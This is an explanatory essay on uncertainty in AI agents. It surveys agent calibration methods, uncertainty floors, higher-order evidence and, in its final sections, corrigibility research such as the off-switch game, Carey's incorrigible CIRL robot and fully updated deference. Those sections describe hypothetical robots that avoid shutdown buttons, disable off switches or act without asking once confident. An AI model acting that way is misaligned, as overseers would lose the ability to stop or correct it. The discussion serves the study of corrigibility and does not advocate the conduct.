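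Zhang and colleagues' system, AUQ, has the agent give a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation of its doubts at every step, and keeps both in the history. If confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders before acting. It generates three new proposals that address the stated doubt, and the system scores each action by adding the confidences of the proposals that chose it and dividing by three. If two proposals choose a drawer with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third chooses the desk with 0.95, the drawer scores 0.57 and the desk 0.32. If the best score is below the threshold and the agent normally sees only its recent steps, it loads the full history and tries again. When one proposal differs from the other two, the best score can be at most 0.67, so any disagreement triggers this second attempt.

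| Agent | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld confidence gap | WebShop success | WebShop confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.6% | 31 points | 29.3% | 34 points |
| Several samples | 69.5% | 19 points | 37.1% | 23 points |
| Stored doubts only | 65.7% | 11 points | 31.4% | 19 points |
| Reconsidering only | 72.9% | 21 points | 38.6% | 21 points |
| Full AUQ | 74.3% | 17 points | 42.9% | 19 points |

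Storing doubts greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the success rate. Reconsidering raised the success rate more. Sampling several answers without AUQ produced more than half of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so much of the improvement may come from extra computation.

Reconsidering can also make an agent more confident in a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded. The full system still fixed more runs than it broke. They report that it corrected 14.3% of the standard agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes, but the difference between these figures equals the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if both are percentages of all tasks.

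### Seven words for certainty

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into two language models. The first maintains a list of short claims about the world, labels each one "confirmed", "almost certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely", "doubtful" or "unknown", and revises the list after every observation. The second chooses an action from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without seeing the full history. Its input therefore stays short, and any earlier guess in the list has a label showing how certain it is.

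Training rewards the first model for making logically consistent updates, for matching its claims and certainty labels to the true state of the game, for the agent completing the task, and for varying its labels. The last reward is meant to stop the model from always using the same certainty label. The second model learns only from success or failure.

Singh and colleagues trained on one type of text adventure and tested on three. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE completed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 58.3% for a model trained to choose actions directly. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Agent-BRACE completed 79.3%, compared with 74.0% for direct training. On cooking tasks, which were not in the training data, the newer model did worse with Agent-BRACE than with direct training, completing 69.0% compared with 75.5%.

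Its beliefs also became more accurate as each game went on. The Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%. This differs from a collapse, in which certainty rises without accuracy.

### Moving the probabilities outside the model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) removes belief updating from the language model. A separate program applies Bayes' rule and gives the model only the resulting probabilities, so the model chooses an action without seeing the history. The paper compares this design with an agent that keeps a written summary of its own beliefs. The comparison used GPT-4o and the tiger task, in which an agent can listen before opening one of two doors.

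The agent with the external program chose the right door in 38 of 40 episodes, compared with 32 for the text-only agent, because it listened more before choosing. The text-only agent always opened a door right after the first report, which is 85% reliable. The agent with the program listened 1.45 more times on average. The best policy over a long run, which is to wait for a lead of two reports, would take about 1.7 more listens than the text-only agent used.

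This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A second run of the Belief-State Engine with the same settings succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%), close to the text-only tracker's 80%. The evaluation also recorded even odds whenever it couldn't read a belief as numbers, and the tracker's recorded belief averaged exactly even odds. Its text summaries may therefore have contained no usable probabilities, in which case the comparison doesn't show how numbers compare with words in general.

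On a larger task, in which the agent probed a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the text-only tracker earned more on average, although the difference was within the margin of error. The abstract of Chattopadhayay and Halder's paper claims improvements on both tasks, comparisons with six methods and a replication on an open model, but the results section reports only two of the comparisons and no replication. The design also requires someone to supply a correct model of the environment, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if that model is wrong.

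### Passing on the alternatives

In Shi and colleagues' system, LProp, a handoff includes several candidate answers instead of one. Each has a weight and a vector of numbers from inside the network that records information about it. When new evidence arrives, the receiver first mixes the old weights with the probabilities that the new evidence suggests:

mixed weight = (1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from new evidence

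It then adjusts each candidate with a learned correction. Suppose the database explanation starts at 90% and the full-disk explanation at 10%, and new evidence alone would give them 20% and 80%. With α = 0.5, the mixed weights are 55% and 45%. A receiver that had inherited only "the database ran out of memory" would have no second candidate whose weight it could raise.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, the system answered 83% correctly with Qwen3-8B, compared with 79% for the best of four other methods. Rejecting the 30% of answers it was least sure about raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. It had the best scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset and used the fewest tokens. Its main limitation is that the list of candidates is fixed at the start. A reserve category can hold some weight for answers not on the list, but the system cannot turn that weight into a new answer. It also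 needs access to the network's internal numbers, which commercial services usually don't provide.

### When to check and when to ask

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate controller that tracks the probability b that a program is correct. The controller can run a lightweight check, ask the language model for a new version, run a full test that takes more resources, or stop. Lightweight checks include a syntax check, a few public tests and a review by another model. The controller learns how often correct and incorrect programs pass each check, then updates b by Bayes' rule.

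Suppose a correct program is worth 100 points and a full test costs 50. A cheap check costs 2, and 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones pass it. Without new versions of the program, the controller's options are worth

full test now = 100b − 50

cheap check first = 57.5b − 12

stop = 0

The preliminary check is best when b is between about 21% and 89%. Below that range, even a pass wouldn't justify running the full test, and above it, the check adds too little information. An overconfident controller skips checks it needs. If the true probability is 60% but the controller puts it at 95%, it runs the full test immediately and earns 10 points on average, instead of the 22.5 it would earn by checking first.

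Papamarkou and colleagues compared policies across six language models and nine coding benchmarks. Always running the full test worked best when it cost less than about a tenth of the reward. At moderate costs, a single public test was often enough to decide, and the controller tied with that rule or did slightly worse. The controller did best when the full test cost about as much as the reward or more. In that range, even a program certain to be correct is hardly worth testing, so much of the controller's advantage must come from skipping the full test.

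The belief also gave useful warnings about programs written by an agent that the controller wasn't directing. Its ranking score, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.87 across two sets of problems, compared with 0.80 for the share of checks passed, though the share of checks passed did slightly better on the easier set. The updates assume that the checks are independent given whether the program is correct. If the reviewing model and the public tests miss the same bug, the controller wrongly treats their two passes as separate evidence that the program is correct.

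The same reasoning applies to asking a person questions. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for deleting the right folder and loses 40 for deleting the wrong one. Asking loses 1 point but always identifies the right folder. The agent should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. If it is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time, it will delete a folder without asking and average 5 points instead of 9. Papamarkou and colleagues describe two systems that plan questions in this way. One chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, and the other asks about missing details before using a tool.

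Telling an agent to seek information may not make it do so. In the biochemical searches, the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces but kept choosing experiments close to those already in their history. Akke and colleagues found that a statistical tool with explicit uncertainty estimates helped only partly. Removing the history restored exploration, which supports their view that the models fixate on the data they are shown. But without its history, an agent that asks people questions could ask the same question again.

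### Floors and flags in these systems

| System | Floor | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| AUQ | None | Low confidence or disagreement triggers reconsideration |
| Agent-BRACE | None, but training rewards varied labels | None |
| Belief-State Engine | None | None |
| LProp | Partial, when α is above zero | None, but reports a confidence |
| Coding controller | On the error rates of the checks | Withholds the full test until it is worth its cost |

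The coding controller has the clearest floor. If all 20 correct programs in its calibration data passed a check, the raw counts would give a correct program zero chance of failing it, so one failure would permanently rule a program out. Papamarkou and colleagues add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the counts, which raises that chance to 1 in 22. This limits how much a single failed check can count against a program, but several checks together can still push the belief that it is correct close to 0 or 1.

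LProp's mixing step has the same form as the simplest floor, since it keeps a candidate from falling below α times its weight from the new evidence. But α can be zero, and the learned correction can reduce the weight further. Agent-BRACE's reward for varied labels is an even weaker safeguard. It influences the model only during training, and it can discourage accurate labels, because an agent that has correctly confirmed everything would use only one label.

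AUQ's flag makes the agent think longer but doesn't restrict what it may do. After reconsidering, the agent carries out the winning action. For irreversible actions, a designer would have to add a fallback such as stopping or asking a person. None of the five systems flags a mismatch between what the agent predicted and what happened, so an agent that is confidently and consistently wrong would not trigger a flag.

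## Calibration, humility and the price of never being sure

Designers often set an uncertainty floor by intuition. They can instead calculate it using the logarithmic score, because the score penalizes both doubting something true and nearly ruling out something that then happens.

### Matching a floor to the failure rate

Suppose an agent gives an event a probability of one in a million, and a 1% floor raises that to 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the floor adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the agent's loss. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the event does happen, the loss is 4.6 nats instead of 13.8, so the floor saves 9.2. When a fraction f of such events happen, the floor lowers the average loss if

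9.2 × f > 0.01 × (1 − f)

A 1% floor improves an agent's one-in-a-million forecasts when the actual frequency of those events, f, is above about 1 in 920. If they happen once in 10,000 times, the agent is a hundred times too sure, but the floor would still make its forecasts worse.

With a floor of ε, the average loss per forecast is

−f × ln ε − (1 − f) × ln(1 − ε)

The expected loss is lowest when the floor ε equals the failure rate f, so the floor should match how often the agent's near-certain claims have failed. The table shows the expected total loss, in nats, over 1,000 forecasts of "one in a million".

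| How often the event happens | No floor | 0.1% floor | 1% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 70 | 56 |

The 0.1% floor adds at most about 1 nat to the total and halves the loss of a badly overconfident agent. A designer who is unsure of the failure rate should therefore err on the low side.

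A floor corrects only the most extreme claims. The robot in the first section's calibration table was wrong about 12% of the claims it held with 99% confidence, so it needs a floor of 12%. That floor would lower its 90% claims only to 88%, although just 81% of them were true. To fix those, the designer would have to correct each level of confidence separately.

Near-certain claims rarely fail, which makes their failure rate hard to measure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting 300 claims in a row right. By the same standard, supporting a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million checked claims without an error. A cautious estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, as the controller for coding agents did. After 1,000 claims without an error, this gives a floor of 1 in 1,002, and the floor falls as the record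 grows.

The designer also has to decide which past claims are comparable. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Advancing Certainty* describes a consistent trend for people's confidence ranges to be too narrow on hard problems and, to a lesser extent, too wide on easy ones. If half of an agent's near-certain claims are hard and fail 2% of the time, and the easy half never fail, its overall failure rate is 1%. An uncertainty floor set at that rate would be too low for the hard claims and too high for the easy ones.

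Too much doubt is also a calibration error. In Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016), a former astrophysicist recalls that nervous researchers widened their error bars before publishing. An estimate of 200 to 300 billion solar masses for a galaxy became 100 to 400 billion, in case a later measurement came out at 350. Nobody could then call the paper wrong, but readers got a less precise estimate than the data supported.

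### When the calculation may be flawed

Nobody has a track record for events that would destroy the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose another way to limit confidence in such cases. A report that calculates the chance of a catastrophe gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

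In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

That second term is a floor on the total probability, and its size depends on both factors. If the catastrophe still has only a one-in-a-million probability when the argument is discarded, the total is two in a billion, which is close to the report's figure.

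To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital studies imply that 1% to 2% of the drug doses given are wrong. Ord and colleagues allow that physicists may make fewer mistakes, but they also give an example from physics. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States used about 30 steps of reasoning to put one risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

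That analysis had a flaw. It relied on the survival of planets and stars despite natural collisions, but observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, even if survival is rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The case supports both halves of the formula, because experts had missed a flaw and the risk was apparently still tiny.

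Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, the second term must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flawed safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. This step is the weakest in their reasoning, because they also say that nobody has much idea what the figure should be. Someone who thinks a machine is very unlikely to be capable of destroying the planet could reasonably put it far below 0.15%.

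The formula is more decisive against claims of extreme precision. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the LHC. If the argument behind that estimate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability of disaster could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

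Independent arguments for the same conclusion lower the uncertainty floor. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings combined three arguments in this way. The gain disappears if the arguments rest on the same false premise, just as it does when sensors share an error.

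A critic might say that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply has the same weakness as the symmetry reply to Pascal's mugging, because it is the same argument.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010) discussed the same problem for everyday forecasts in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines a model that gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. That is the confidence inside the argument, while the confidence outside it must also allow for errors such as a bug in the program or a mix-up of the candidates' names. If there is a 1% chance of such an error, and the politician's chance of winning would be 50% without the model,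 the outside confidence is 99.5%.

One objection is that a faulty model could just as easily have understated the politician's chances. Alexander answers that discarding a faulty model leaves the forecaster with what they believed without it, here 50%. A lottery is different because, with a billion players, each player's chance is one in a billion before anyone makes an argument. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no reason to think it favors any particular player, so the tiny probability already matches the starting point and needs no correction.

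An argument someone trusts at 99% can therefore lower a probability by at most a factor of 100. Alexander's most extreme example of ignoring this limit is a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 against a living cell forming by chance and treated them as the odds that God created it.

Another forum post, *Advancing Certainty*, argues that aspiring rationalists fear overconfidence so much that they overcorrect. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who said he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. But an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed also needs support. Someone who gives every argument a 1% chance of being flawed, however well people have checked it, has set a floor on uncertainty without looking at how often such arguments fail.

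### Does anything have to be certain?

The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, because probabilities rest on evidence that an agent knows for sure. Richard Jeffrey disagreed. His position, radical probabilism, is that nobody knows any fact for certain, including what they have just observed.

Bayes' rule in its usual form needs an observation to condition on, so Jeffrey proposed a more general update:

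new P(A) = P(A | B) × new P(B) + P(A | not B) × new P(not B)

The robot with the window camera can use this when the picture is blurred. If it starts from even odds and is only 90% sure that the picture shows a window, the probability of the kitchen rises to 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) instead of 80%.

The rule makes each observation count for less, but it doesn't create an uncertainty floor. Radical probabilism, like Cromwell's rule, excludes only complete certainty. Ten independent glimpses of this strength would still bring the odds to about 35,000 to 1.

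### Evidence of one's own unreliability

A pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach the next airport and is 99% confident. Then a warning light indicates low oxygen in the cockpit. Pilots short of oxygen feel just as sure, but suppose they get such calculations right only 60% of the time. The light is evidence about the pilot's reasoning, not about the fuel. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence.

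Some philosophers think the pilot should lower their confidence to 60%. Others answer that if the calculation was correct, the fuel gauge and the map still support 99%, and a warning about the pilot can't change that. A compromise view is that the pilot can stay 99% sure of having enough fuel while being only 60% sure of having reasoned correctly, but this doesn't settle whether to fly on.

For an agent that has to act, the scores support the first view. Over many flights with the light on, stating 99% produces an average loss of 1.85 nats, compared with 0.67 for stating 60%. Pilots who reasoned correctly do score worse if they lower their confidence, but they can't tell from the cockpit that their reasoning was correct.

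Disagreement with an equal is similar evidence. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes two people with the same intelligence, information and starting assumptions. One is 80% confident in a claim and the other is 20% confident. At least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has reason to think it was the other person. If they have no time to resolve the dispute, both should move to 50%.

If people adjust for their peers' opinions before they report their own, others may count the same opinion twice. *In defence of epistemic modesty* therefore separates someone's confidence "by my lights", perhaps 80%, from their confidence after allowing for their peers, perhaps 60%. It recommends privately relying on the second figure but reporting the first, which is usually more useful for others to combine.

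Doubt of this kind seems to have no natural end, because an agent that doubts its reasoning can also doubt its estimate of that doubt. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that no argument can fully account for its own possible flaws, because that would take a further argument. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure of something. At each level of doubt, it gives a 10% chance that all its reasoning so far was worthless, in which case it would return to 50%. After ten levels it is 67% sure, and after fifty it is back at about 50%.

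If the doubts instead shrink tenfold at each level, from 10% at the first to 1% at the second and so on, the agent ends up at 93.6% however many levels it adds. Ord and colleagues apply a similar calculation to their own paper and conclude that even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, a reader should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

An agent can use its track record to stop the regress in practice. If its final forecasts at 99% have come true 97% of the time, the two-point gap reflects errors at every level, both in its reasoning and in its corrections to that reasoning. The record is only a guide to similar cases, so the regress is hardest to stop for unprecedented events.

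### Doubt about goals and the off switch

An agent can also be unsure what its goal should be. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed, a robot tries to benefit a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and being off is worth zero. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10 on average. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is worth 10p, because the person blocks the bad case. When p is at least one half, the gain from deferring is therefore

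10p − (20p − 10) = 10(1 − p)

| Robot's confidence p | Act at once | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from asking disappears only when the robot is certain. But if asking takes up time worth 0.5 points to the person, the robot stops asking once p exceeds 95%. This is Chow's rule again, with a loss of 10 for an error and 0.5 for abstaining.

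If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, the gain falls to 10(1 − p − e), so the robot should act alone once the person is more likely to be wrong than the robot is, even if asking carries no penalty. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an assistant is 90% sure its owner will like a hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring to a perfectly reliable owner is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

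Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With a 2% error rate, the assistant would ignore the owner's answer if it were free to, so hearing the answer does net harm only if the assistant has promised to obey it. An agent that is averse to ambiguity may refuse even free information, as the maximin agent does with the painted coin. Neth concludes that whether a robot defers depends on its prior over human preferences, which is presumably as hard to get right as the reward function it was meant to replace.

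*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When every candidate goal is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot that is unsure of a person's goals but still ignores an order to stop. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either +2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the person has. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot counts the −50 as +54.

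The faulty robot still doesn't know which preferences the person has, but it considers the risky action better either way, so nothing the person does can change its choice. In 5% of cases this loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other case scores more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

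The true preferences aren't among the sets this robot considers, just as the truth was missing from the other agent's two wrong models of a fair coin, and a floor under each set wouldn't add them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that modifies itself could lose the truth later. If it drops a concept such as consent because the concept seems irrelevant to its reward, it will treat people's corrections about consent as noise.

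Carey then tries a robot that must shut down on command, whatever it believes. The person orders the safe action and stops the robot if it disobeys. This earns 1 point in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9. However, the faulty robot will avoid the button if it finds a way. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it at all better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and that the robot has some small incentive to keep.

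### Fully updated deference

Another objection is about what the robot will learn later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with a robot that gives equal probability to three possible goals. While pursuing the first, it sees its programmers reach for the off switch and concludes that this goal was wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points by pursuing the right goal and nothing by pursuing the wrong one, so guessing earns 5 on average. The programmers know the right goal but are less capable, and would earn 7 without the robot. Shutting down then looks better than guessing. But the robot could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue it for 10 points. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

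Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a robot that could still learn something would act cautiously and ask permission, unless its intended action was guaranteed to be harmless. In his view, the objection assumes a robot whose prior gives zero probability to what people really want, which Cromwell's rule warns against. He added that a robot whose best available goal was only 0.1% off might still serve people far better than their own efforts.

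Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from human values. According to the post, the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a model of human goals that nobody can correct. If so, it would resist shutdown exactly when people most needed to stop it. Otherwise, resisting shutdown in order to learn would do them little harm.

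### A floor under goal uncertainty

A designer could keep the robot from ever becoming sure by setting an uncertainty floor of 1%, which caps its confidence in either remaining goal at 99%. The plan to resist, learn and act would then be worth 9.9 points to the robot instead of 10, while shutting down would still be worth 7. The floor would have to be 30% to make shutdown as attractive, and that would leave the robot badly confused about everything else it does for people.

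The general reason, according to Arbital, is that an agent that maximizes expected value averages over any uncertainty that no observation can resolve. It then behaves as if it had a single fixed goal, here a blend weighted 99% to 1%. Asking is valuable only if the answer might change what the agent does, so if no answer can move the uncertainty floor, the agent stays uncertain but has no reason to ask.

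A robot can also remain permanently unsure without a designed uncertainty floor. Suppose it thinks a person is equally likely to want coffee, which is only at the counter, or a snack, which is at both the counter and the cupboard. If snack-seekers choose either place equally often, seeing the person walk to the counter raises the robot's belief in coffee only to 67%, however sensibly the person acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling and treats it as a limitation, because the person has no way to make the robot understand.

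A floor works better when each action raises a new question that the person can answer. In the game with payoffs of +10 and −10, a floor of 6% keeps the gain from deferring at 0.6 points or more, so a robot that loses 0.5 points by asking will always ask. But if the robot is actually right 99.9% of the time, each question gains only 0.01 points on average and still loses 0.5. The floor also preserves only the robot's incentive to learn the answer. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

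### Accurate doubt and cautious policy

"Humility" can mean calibration, which is having as much doubt as the evidence supports, or it can mean following a rule no matter how sure the agent is. Carey's forced shutdown and a requirement to ask before deleting anything permanently are examples of the second kind.

Designers make an agent's forecasts less accurate when they inflate its doubt to make it cautious. If the agent's claims fail 0.1% of the time, a 6% uncertainty floor makes its average logarithmic loss about eight times what it would be with accurate probabilities. The errors also compound in plans that use those claims. A plan that depends on 20 independent claims would appear to have a 29% chance of working, when the real figure is 98%. If designers instead required the agent to get permission for irreversible actions, it would ask the same questions where they matter, and its other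 forecasts would stay intact.

An agent that is sure it is right sees a rule as an obstacle and may look for a way around it, as Carey's faulty robot did. Accurate doubt gives the agent its own reason to accept correction, but only while it expects to learn from people. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Elliott Thornley that relies on neither uncertainty nor a forced override. His agent would have incomplete preferences, like Bewley's, and would be neutral between running for a shorter time and a longer one. It could be certain of its goals and still have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
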